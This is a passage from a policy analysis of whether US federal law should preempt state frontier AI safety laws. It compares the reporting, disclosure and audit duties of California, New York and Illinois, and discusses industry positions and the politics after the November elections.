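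Both estimates also omit any harm that state laws might prevent, and neither names two enacted laws that conflict. But CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, described a real difficulty at a December 2026 panel, where he said that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

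### How many state laws concern frontier models?

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The number introduced is a poor guide to companies' obligations, since almost nine in ten of the bills hadn't become law. New York's legislators, for example, introduced 131 bills and enacted five.

The 131 laws CCIA cites can't include any of the three frontier safety laws, because its source was a list last updated on July 10, 2025. Newsom signed California's SB 53 more than eleven weeks later, and New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws after that.

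Most state AI laws cover subjects other than frontier AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* examined 276 state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, including budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It found a growing consensus rather than a contradictory patchwork. But laws that share an aim, such as protecting children, may still require companies to comply in different ways.

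The evidence of a patchwork is better outside frontier safety. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes separate patchworks in areas such as algorithmic pricing. California amended its AI Transparency Act in 2025 to require large online platforms to label AI-generated content, and Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to fix the change before it took effect. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

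Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third may scale back. These figures don't measure actual costs, but a small company that uses AI to screen job applicants could face real differences between states. The frontier laws place no duties on such a company, so its concerns are a reason to harmonise hiring or pricing rules, not to repeal SB 53.

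### How closely the three frontier laws agree

New York's legislators originally wrote a law whose definitions, duties and penalties differed considerably from California's, then amended it in early 2026 to match California's much more closely. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Illinois then adopted the same scope and core duties and added an audit requirement. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws look intentionally coordinated and together form "a coherent compliance regime".

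The remaining differences are easy to reconcile on paper:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How a large developer could satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release | Publish one report |
| Ordinary critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report everywhere within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Report everywhere within 24 hours |
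| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year | Update one set of facts every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Commission one audit |

None of these duties prevents a company from meeting another, but following the strictest rule, a 72-hour deadline, means having staff on call at weekends. A hurried report is also more likely to contain mistakes than one written over two weeks. Three attorneys general could interpret similar words differently, so a developer might satisfy one of them and still have to defend the same conduct to the others.

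State laws may also diverge. California's agencies have proposed that the state license auditors, whom it might also assign to developers, while Illinois requires developers to hire their own. Unless one state accepted the other's auditor, a developer could have to pay for two audits of the same safety framework. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but finds that states still differ on definitions and scope. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger for future laws than for current ones.

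### OpenAI's call for national rules

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This was partly a return to its 2024 position, when it favoured federal rules in a letter opposing SB 1047.

OpenAI's call for a mandatory rule weakens the patchwork argument as a reason to have no binding rules. Politicians can't easily claim that leading companies would find any such rule unbearable when one of those companies has asked for it. The timing gives some reason for caution, because the call came two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

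But a company can want a mandatory national rule partly because such a rule would override stricter state rules. A better test of OpenAI's position is whether it would accept a federal floor, which would let California keep adding duties. Its August request for a stronger SB 53 suggests it can accept some state rules.

The wider industry hasn't settled on a position either. Schruers said in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonised national approach was what mattered. He also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one. By contrast, CCIA's case for preemption a year earlier included no federal safety duties.

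### The case for letting states experiment

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and thinks they should be able to try rules that Congress can later copy. This has already happened with frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, and it would extend Illinois's yearly audit requirement nationwide.

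New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* argues that Frazier and Thierer present a "false choice" between a coherent federal law and a patchwork, because the real alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal AI law. This argument was strong against the 2025 ban, which came with no federal duties, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state duties with stricter ones.

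States can also correct their mistakes faster than Congress usually does, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 law, though the lawsuits may have influenced that decision. But EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

The state experiments have produced few results so far. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. If Congress adopted the audit requirement in 2027, it would do so before any state had tried it.

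Supporters of preemption also argue, separately from cost, that because a developer will usually follow the strictest rule everywhere, California's legislators can shape the AI that people in Ohio use, although Ohioans can't vote them out. Obernolte and Trahan make the related point in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks "don't stop at state lines". But when developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, a state's safety rule can also protect people elsewhere. Fiefia accepts part of the argument, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government while states handled fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

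### After the November elections

The Democrats' gains make a ban on state laws much less likely, but don't make a federal safety law certain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. A bill also usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so even one that Trump was willing to sign would need some Republican support.

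A federal floor is hard to sell to a president who asked for a minimally burdensome standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. Trahan may instead advance her bill without Obernolte, which would please supporters of state laws but make Republican votes harder to win. An obvious bargain would pair a ceiling limited to catastrophic risk with strong federal duties, much like the July bill.

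Neither Fiefia, Schruers nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. In the meantime, the states are likely to do more. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in his party's primary, plans to bring back his Utah bill. Crowell & Moring report that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is moving to Congress, where he wants federal safety standards with independent verification.
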